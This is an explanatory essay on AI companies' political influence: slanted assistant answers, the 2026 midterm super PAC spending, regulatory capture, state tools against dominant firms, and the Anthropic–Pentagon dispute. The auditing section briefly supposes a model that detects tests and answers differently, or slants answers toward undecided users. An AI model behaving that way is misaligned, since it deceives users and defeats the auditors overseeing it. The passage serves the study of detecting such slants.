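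Search provides a clearer case of self-interest. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping comparison service above rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google was seeking customers rather than political power, but a company could use the same method on questions about its own regulation. No AI company is yet known to have secretly slanted its assistant to influence a law.

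A supplier might be able to influence a vote without addressing voters itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all use the same few models, the companies behind those models can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Suppose both sides in the data center vote use the same supplier's model to answer voters' questions. If the model produces strong arguments against the tax and weak ones for it, the supplier gains even though both campaigns have equal access.

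### Reasons to expect smaller effects in practice

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a typical 14-minute conversation would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Political persuasion generally has little effect in real campaigns. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

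Studies of social media feeds are closer to the less visible ways an assistant could influence people. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual ranking of posts with a chronological one for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. After three months, the users had seen quite different material, but their political attitudes were much the same. In a 2023 experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm's became more conservative over seven weeks, especially in their policy priorities. Switching from the algorithm to a chronological feed had no comparable effect, so this kind of influence may persist after the algorithm is turned off.

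The main obstacle for a campaign is getting people's attention. A company whose assistant has a billion users already has their attention, but most of their conversations with it aren't about politics. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, 4 million of them use the assistant, and 5 percent of those users discuss the election with it. If one in ten of these 200,000 people switches sides, as in Canada and Poland, and a third of those stay switched, about 6,700 votes change. This changes the margin by 0.13 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. If half of the users discussed the election with the assistant, the margin would change by 1.3 points. Both figures are probably too high for a slant subtle enough to escape notice.

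Users can also choose an assistant that already agrees with them, which would reinforce their views more than change them. This protects people best on issues they know and care about. Few people choose an assistant for what it says about electricity taxes, but AI companies often have a stake in technical questions like this, and the Washington experiment found people's views on such questions easy to change.

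Rival assistants might also offset one another's influence. Suppose one assistant has 60 percent of users and moves them 2 points against the data center tax, while another has 40 percent and moves them 2 points in favor. The average user moves only 0.4 points against it. But if both suppliers would have to pay the tax, both assistants might argue against it, and the average user would move the full 2 points. Competition therefore protects users least on questions where the whole industry has the same interest.

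### Remedies and their limits

A company can publish a behavior specification, a document that describes how its models should act. In its specification, OpenAI prohibits the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and omission as steering. After the incident in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. Journalists and regulators can hold a company to the standards it publishes. But these documents don't prove that the model follows them, and a published prompt doesn't reveal a slant that the company trained into the model.

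Outside auditors can check the answers themselves. Suppose they ask the same question many times before and after an update and count how often the answer opens with an argument against the tax. If the share starts near one half and changes by d, the number of answers they need from each version is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. A change of 10 percentage points takes about 390 answers from each version and a change of 1 point takes about 39,000. At 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, even the larger test would cost only about $400.

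Auditors may have difficulty knowing which questions to ask a model. They might test a thousand questions about elections and miss the one about electricity taxes. A model might also detect a test and answer differently, or slant its answers only for users whose stored conversations suggest they are undecided. Auditors can't easily rule this out from the public product alone, so they would need access to the model and its training records. 80,000 Hours recommends audits for secret loyalties, but a company whose AI was far more sophisticated than the auditors' tools might be able to hide such loyalties.

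Auditors would also have to decide what counts as neutral. Giving both sides equal space is fair when experts are divided but misleading when nearly all the evidence supports one side. In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test of about 500 questions and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. OpenAI wrote both the questions and the definition of bias, and used one of its own models to grade the answers.

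Warning users has had mixed results. In the 2017 search experiments, detailed alerts about biased rankings cut the shift in voting preferences from 39 to 14 percent, and only alternating the two candidates' pages eliminated it. In the experiments with writing assistants, warnings had no effect. Shorter, slower replies would probably make assistants less persuasive, but they would also make them less useful.

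A second AI, such as the personal AI that Buterin proposes, could check the first by listing the facts an answer left out or showing how rival assistants answered the same question. For the data center vote, it might report that only one of five assistants had not mentioned electricity bills. It would help less if all five had left them out, or if its developer had trained it on the answers of the assistant it was meant to check. Users would also have to install it and read its findings, and people who already trust their assistant have little reason to do either.

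## Lawful political influence by AI companies

An AI company that wants to stop a tax on data centers can hire lobbyists, pay for campaign advertisements or give legislators a draft of the law it would prefer, all without slanting its chatbot's answers. These methods are legal in the United States, within limits. The November 2026 midterm elections for Congress are the best test so far of how much they achieve.

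### How companies influence policy

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and officials directly, usually through paid specialists. Lobbyists often get a hearing because they know things that a busy official doesn't, such as what a reporting rule would cost. Federal law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Full-year totals for 2026 aren't available yet because the last quarterly reports are due in January 2027.

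These totals are a poor measure of access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But none had shipped by May, and members of Congress are now pushing for a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

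Campaign money mostly goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Companies also help write bills and endorse them. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, and the governor signed it that month. A company that endorses a bill tells legislators that its rules are workable, and the company can ask for changes before endorsing it.

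Finally, people move between industry and government. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise Trump's White House on AI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Governments gain expertise this way, but an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently. Advisory posts are a less secure source of influence. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia to an AI safety board, and the next administration dismissed the department's advisers nine months later.

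### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulator or law meant to govern it. In the classic explanation, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

His reasoning starts from how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose a rule earns five AI companies $100 million each and costs 100 million households $5 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company would spend $10 million to get the rule, while hardly any household would spend an afternoon fighting it. Politicians need votes and money, and the companies are the ones offering them.

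Stigler thought industries mainly want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and help keeping prices up from government. In one test of his theory, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed more with railroads, and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

Another economist, Sam Peltzman, added in 1976 that politicians who favor an industry too much lose votes, so they give it only part of what it wants. Companies should therefore get more of what they want on issues that voters follow less closely.

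### Why companies spend so little

If policy is worth so much to companies, it is odd that they don't spend more on politics. Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and AI companies are a good example. Suppose a national law that overrode state AI rules would be worth $5 billion to the industry. Spending $54 million on it would pay off if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than

$54 million / $5 billion ≈ 1.1 percentage points

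One explanation is that companies leave the expense to others. A company that paid the whole cost but received only a fifth of the benefit would need an increase of 5.4 points.

Money also buys less political influence than people think. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and most of the results showed no significant effect. Politicians can't sign an enforceable contract to vote a certain way, so a donor may get nothing.

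A super PAC might also influence legislation without spending anything, for example if a legislator drops a bill because the group might spend $10 million against her. No record would show that influence. Bachrach and Baratz would call dropping the bill a nondecision. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, believes that the largest AI super PAC network wanted to frighten lawmakers in this way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

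The puzzle would be greater if AI companies grew enormously. If the same law were worth $500 billion to them, spending $54 million would pay off if it raised the law's chances of passing by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Companies could also afford to spend far more, although that wouldn't necessarily persuade more voters.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 midterms

The network Haworth had in mind is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It advocates light regulation and a single national set of AI rules.

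Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic specified that its money could not go toward elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

Meta built its own network of super PACs. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

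Published totals for the midterms differ because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries |

NDTV Profit gives the first two figures, which add up to $117 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the $79 million figure, which comes from a tracker run by the researcher Molly White. The networks' own totals probably include state races, staff and general advertising. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which a count of spending on congressional races leaves out.

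The money can also be hard to trace. Several of the committees have generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, which belongs to Public First's network. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If the allegation is correct, that spending fails the working test for a non-coercive route, which requires a leader to break no law.

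#### The Bores primary

The two networks spent the most on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law regulating advanced AI. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, which took opposite sides. Stan counts about $23 million, with more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. The totals may differ because they include different committees or filing dates.

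Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted. But his side spent almost twice as much as the other, so money alone can't explain the outcome. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't gain an ally in Congress. It may still have benefited if other legislators became more afraid to sponsor AI bills.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. The network announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the election cycle but finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

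#### The general election

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The final share was probably higher, because committees linked to Leading the Future spent heavily on one Senate race in the last weeks of the campaign.

That race was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator, Darline Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Reported industry spending on Graham ranges from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lower figure covers only American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican committee. The higher one includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

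In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in the same poll 23 percent called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that restricted data centers.

The number of votes the issue moved is harder to estimate. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans in which opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. But Democrats also benefited from high prices and an unpopular war with Iran, and some people may have turned against data centers because politicians they already liked had done so.

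### What the win rates show

By early counts, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won (85 percent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* reports that Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost one of them. Leading the Future can therefore win at most 42 races.

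Leading the Future's high win rate is weak evidence of influence because most of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that, without its help, 40 of the 48 had a 98 percent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 would still win on average. Most of its success could therefore be what Brian Barry calls luck, meaning that it would have got what it wanted without trying.

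A low win rate is just as hard to interpret. Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, but of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000, only two won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. Many of them would have lost however much he spent, because he backed Republicans in a year when Democrats gained at least 45 House seats.

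A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began. White's tracker, in *Election results*, partly does this by separating races that forecasters considered competitive from those with a clear favorite. Leading the Future did badly in its riskier races. Besides Graham's race, it lost House races in Montana and North Carolina, where it had spent over $500,000 each. But a few losses in a Democratic landslide don't prove that the spending had no effect.

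Even a decisive effect on elections wouldn't show influence over policy, since winners don't always do what their backers want. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. To test for that influence, researchers would need to compare how members of Congress with and without the group's support vote on AI bills, after matching them by party, district and earlier views.

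Donations may secure access to policymakers more reliably than they secure votes. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an activist group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available at least three times as often when the request described the attendees as donors.

Access is most useful for stopping a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. Democrats will have only 56 seats in January and would need Republican help to pass AI regulation, which Trump could veto. But the same obstacles make the industry's main demand harder to achieve.

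### The fight over state AI laws

AI companies want preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow them down and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). States can keep writing their own laws until Congress passes such a law.

| Date | What companies or their allies wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
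| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Federal action against state laws | Trump told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones |
| May 2026 | A veto of Connecticut's broad AI law | The governor signed it |
| May 2026 | An end to Colorado's 2024 AI law, which xAI challenged in court | The state replaced it with a weaker law |
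| June 2026 | A three-year override in a House draft | Congress hasn't passed one |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | A sponsor is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports most of these outcomes, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) provides the details about Colorado. The industry got its best results from the president and from a state that was facing lawsuits. It has failed for 17 months to get the override through Congress, even with Trump's support.

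The White House also helped stop a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable". It died in the state senate, though a state House committee had approved it without dissent. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

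Companies do have a reasonable case for common rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, pointed to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. Fiefia answered that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies consistency without weakening the rules. A company that resists such a law probably wants weaker rules as well as common ones.

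### Private certification in California

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was one of two California bills from 2025 on who should check AI systems. It would have let the state approve private organizations to certify them. An early version also gave developers of certified systems some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, a protection that few other industries have.

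The danger was that certifiers would depend on fees from the companies they checked. A developer that could choose its certifier might hire a more lenient one. Critics made the same complaint about the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. It offered developers no protection from lawsuits, but honest auditors might have made developers' safety claims more believable. Neither bill became law in 2025.

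### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, but the accord's national commitments were not legally binding. The accord was more useful to companies that wanted to avoid binding rules, because they could point to it when legislators asked what they were doing about safety. The industry did not get preemption of state laws, because a voluntary agreement can't override them.

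### Participation or capture?

Companies that support AI rules may just be taking part in politics like everybody else. They know more than legislators about how their systems work, and a law written without their input might require tests that nobody can run. They can also sincerely want regulation. A company that would like to spend more on safety may fear losing customers to rivals that spend less, and a law that binds everyone removes that fear.

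People who suspect capture point out that rules can protect the companies that already lead. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful AI models. Critics saw the proposal as the kind of barrier to new competitors that Stigler had described. If a license costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the license, while a startup with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

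A company can support a law out of both principle and self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they could sell more. Anthropic had already published a safety plan when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from it and made its rivals do something similar. The endorsement fits a sincere belief in safety plans and self-interest equally well.

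The terms of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. Capture is a better explanation for a company's support when the rule codifies what the company already does and stops states from requiring more. If the rule instead forces the company to do something new and expensive, and lets regulators tighten the requirements later, capture is a poor explanation.

The split in the industry also makes complete capture less likely. Public First's money helped elect legislators who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, which Leading the Future is very unlikely to have done. But both networks are enthusiastic about AI and funded largely by people with ties to the industry. They compete over how strictly to regulate AI, and voters who want much less AI have to look elsewhere for support. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the industry's influence,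 launched only in June. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that it spent more than $1 million opposing two House candidates, both of whom lost.

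## Whether states can check a dominant AI company

People who doubt that an AI company could ever dominate a country usually point out that the company still operates in countries with police, courts and armies, however many elections it helps to win.

### Why wealth might stay at the mercy of force

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in October 2003. By the end of 2004, the government had auctioned off the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos, to collect disputed taxes, and a state-owned rival soon acquired it. His wealth couldn't protect him, because ownership is only worth something if courts and police respect it.

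An AI company is in some ways easier to seize than an oil company. Its data centers are huge, immovable and dependent on a great deal of electricity, so the police could shut one down in an afternoon. The police could also reach its managers, and its money is in banks that obey court orders. As Hale argued, a company's power to withhold its product already depends on the state's willingness to enforce its property rights. Davidson expects a government to step in before one company outgrows the rest of the world.

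This is good evidence that a state would win an open fight with a company, but not that it would start one. Officials have to see a reason to act, agree among themselves and find a suitable legal power. They may also hesitate if shutting down the data center would shut down hospitals that depend on it.

### The state's tools

| Tool | What the state does | How fast it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Sues to stop a company from excluding rivals, or to break it up | Years. The United States sued Google over search in October 2020 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025 |
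| Taxes | Takes a share of profits, or charges for computing power | Months. Britain announced a windfall tax on oil and gas profits in May 2022 and enacted it in July |
| Licensing | Forbids a company to operate without a permit, which the state can suspend | Years to set up, then days |
| Export controls | Requires permission to sell chips or models abroad | Days. In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips to China, effective at once |
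| Emergency production orders | Makes a company serve the government first, or on the government's terms | Days to issue, but a court may block them |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Stops buying from a company, and may stop contractors from using its products | Days to order, months to carry out |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership | Days, if the legislature agrees. Britain announced it would nationalize the bank Northern Rock on a Sunday in February 2008 and owned it by Friday |

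The fast tools work quickly only where a law already authorizes them or the legislature is willing to pass one in a hurry. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so.

The tools also affect a company's power differently. A tax takes some of its money but leaves its customers as dependent on it as before. Export controls shrink its foreign business but may not affect its position at home. Nationalization transfers the owners' power to the government.

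Emergency production orders are the least familiar of these tools. In the United States, the Defense Production Act authorizes them. It is a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes two powers in the Act. The government routinely uses one to have its orders filled first. The other lets it force a company to accept a contract, or allocate the company's services on conditions the president chooses, and governments have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

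The government's power over an AI company under the Act would depend largely on what it demanded. If it wanted an existing model without the contract terms that limit its use, it could argue that it was buying the same product on new terms. The Act doesn't clearly allow the government to make the company retrain the model, since that would be demanding a product the company doesn't make. Refusing an order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein thinks a company would probably comply under protest and go to court. He adds that the threat alone might change what the company does.

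### Four conditions for using them

A state can use these tools against a dominant AI company only if it

1. notices the company's power in time,
2. wants to act,
3. can act without relying on the company's own systems, and
4. acts before the company's lead is irreversible.

#### Noticing in time

Regulators mostly learn about a company from its products, its financial reports, its rivals' complaints and its employees. An AI company could weaken all of these sources by keeping its best model for itself. Regulators would have no product to test, and the profits might appear only later, in other businesses. If AI systems also did most of the research, fewer employees would know enough to warn anybody. 80,000 Hours expects that organizations may increasingly replace staff with AI until very few people hold the power inside them.

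AI could also help regulators, who might use it to read a million internal documents in a day. But they would need the right to demand the documents, and an AI that could understand them and didn't come from the company under investigation.

#### Wanting to act: the intelligence curse

Lobbying and donations can make officials reluctant to act. A deeper problem arises if the government comes to depend on the company's taxes. In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this kind of problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil. An oil state can sell its oil whether or not its people are healthy, educated or content, so its rulers have less reason to look after them. Drago and Laine fear that when AI does most of the valuable work, governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people generally.

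80,000 Hours argues that a government gains by serving its citizens even if it doesn't care about them, because healthy, happy citizens are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Most of that gain would vanish if AI companies supplied nearly all of the government's revenue. Elections might continue, but a vote every few years would give citizens little influence if the economy changed very quickly.

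The dependence would also make the government reluctant to restrain the companies. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes, most of them on people's work, supplied about 84 percent of US federal revenue. If AI companies supplied 60 percent instead, the government would lose 15 percent of its revenue from a new rule that cut their tax payments by a quarter. If they supplied only 2 percent, it would lose half of 1 percent from the same rule.

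One reply is that the resource curse is disputed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found little sign that growing reliance on resources had made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Countries that lead in AI might also stay democratic if their institutions are strong beforehand. But Norway's government never relied on oil alone, because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes.

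Another reply is that voters don't need to be productive to have influence. Retired people pay little tax on wages and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is a strong point as long as elections decide who governs, but a government that no longer needs many people to run its army and offices could ignore an election more easily.

A government could also distribute the money to residents, as Alaska has done since 1982 with a yearly dividend from its oil fund. People who live on such a payment are better off than people who get nothing, but they depend on the government to keep paying it. Drago and Laine would rather spread AI that makes ordinary workers more valuable, so that governments still need those workers.

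Ireland is a closer comparison than any oil state, because it relies on a handful of American companies for much of its corporation tax. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland wanted to keep the company and fought the order alongside it for eight years, losing in 2024. The government said it was defending its tax system. Ireland kept serving its citizens, however, so the case gives much stronger support to the claim that dependent governments protect their big taxpayers than to the rest of the resource curse.

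#### Acting without the company's systems

Suppose a competition authority uses the dominant company's assistant to write its emails, search its files and draft its legal arguments. The company might be able to read the authority's plan for investigating it. Even if contracts and encryption prevented that, the authority would have to keep paying the company during the case, or retrain its staff to work without the assistant before starting. The tax office, the courts and the police might be in the same position.

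This condition is harder to meet with AI than with earlier technology, because the officials who used to do the work may have left, like the insurers' claims staff. The state is much freer to act if it runs the model on its own computers, where the supplier can't access it or switch it off.

#### Acting before the lead is irreversible

If a company doubles in size every *d* months, then a tool that takes *t* months will meet a company that has grown by a factor of

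2^(t/d)

A company that doubles every year would grow 32-fold during a five-year antitrust case, and one that doubles every six months would grow about a thousandfold. Either company would barely grow during a nationalization that took five days.

Governments have seized very large companies, so size alone doesn't make a company's lead irreversible. The lead becomes irreversible when every means of checking the company would do the state more harm than it could bear, or when the state no longer controls the people and machines needed to carry out its orders. That point could pass without anyone knowing. This is a reason to pass laws in advance that let the state act quickly, though a government could also use such laws to punish its critics.

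### Britain and the East India Company

The British Parliament took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to end the East India Company's power. The company began as a trading business. In 1765, after military victories, it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000.

Britain was slow to notice what the East India Company was doing in Bengal, because news took about six months to arrive by sea. It also had financial reasons to ignore it. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

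Parliament got its chance to control the company in 1772, when the company ran out of money and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their letters about government and war in India. In 1784, another act put a government board over the company's political decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading business in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

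Britain could act against the East India Company without relying on the company's own systems, because the company's soldiers were in India while its directors, shareholders and charter were in London. Parliament could also change the charter's terms when it came up for renewal every 20 years. If an AI company's power doubled every year, reforms at that pace would come too late.

The case of the East India Company is a poor guide in two respects. First, the company ruled Indians by force, so its rise was not peaceful, even if its dealings with Parliament mostly were. Second, when Parliament removed it, the Crown governed India instead, and Indians had no more say than before. A state can therefore check a company without spreading power more widely.

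### China and Ant Group

Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and had become one of China's largest sources of consumer loans. Banks supplied nearly all the money, and Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans on its own books. In autumn 2020, Ant was about to sell shares for about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

On October 24, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. On November 2, they summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of joint loans themselves, 15 times the portion Ant funded. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was to begin. Regulators later made Ant reorganize under banking-style supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company.

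China met all four conditions. It had watched Ant's lending grow for years and did not depend on Ant's taxes. The exchange, the regulators and the largest banks all answered to the state, none of them needed Ant's software to give or obey an order, and the share sale had not yet happened.

The state had good reason to regulate Ant, because a lender that keeps 2 percent of the risk has little incentive to be careful. But the timing suggests that the speech also influenced the decision, which Ant had no realistic way to challenge in court. A state that can stop its most powerful company in ten days could just as easily do so for bad reasons.

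### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

The best recent American test is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, over what the department could do with Anthropic's Claude models. The dispute shows how a powerful government behaves when an AI supplier refuses its terms, though Anthropic had several competitors and was not dominant.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or use the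 Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without restrictions. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national defense and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies acted within hours. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat of a production order.

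#### The legal position

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |
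| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it followed from the contract dispute |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models. She noted that the day after the department completed the designation, a senior official emailed the company that a deal was "very close". She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

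The appeals court in Washington did not dispute her reading of the narrower law, but it held that the other law doesn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones. National Law Review suggests that a software company might qualify as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

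The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

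#### What each side could do to the other

The government noticed the problem easily because the restrictions were written into a contract, and it plainly wanted to act, but it had more difficulty doing without Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

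Anthropic had no way to use this dependence during a military operation. According to evidence in the California case, it could not see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down. The department therefore had time to move to other suppliers. By November 20, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department was no longer using Claude for war or supply chain activities.

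Exclusion seems to have done limited damage to Anthropic, which has many other customers. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Judge Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, which could have done far more damage.

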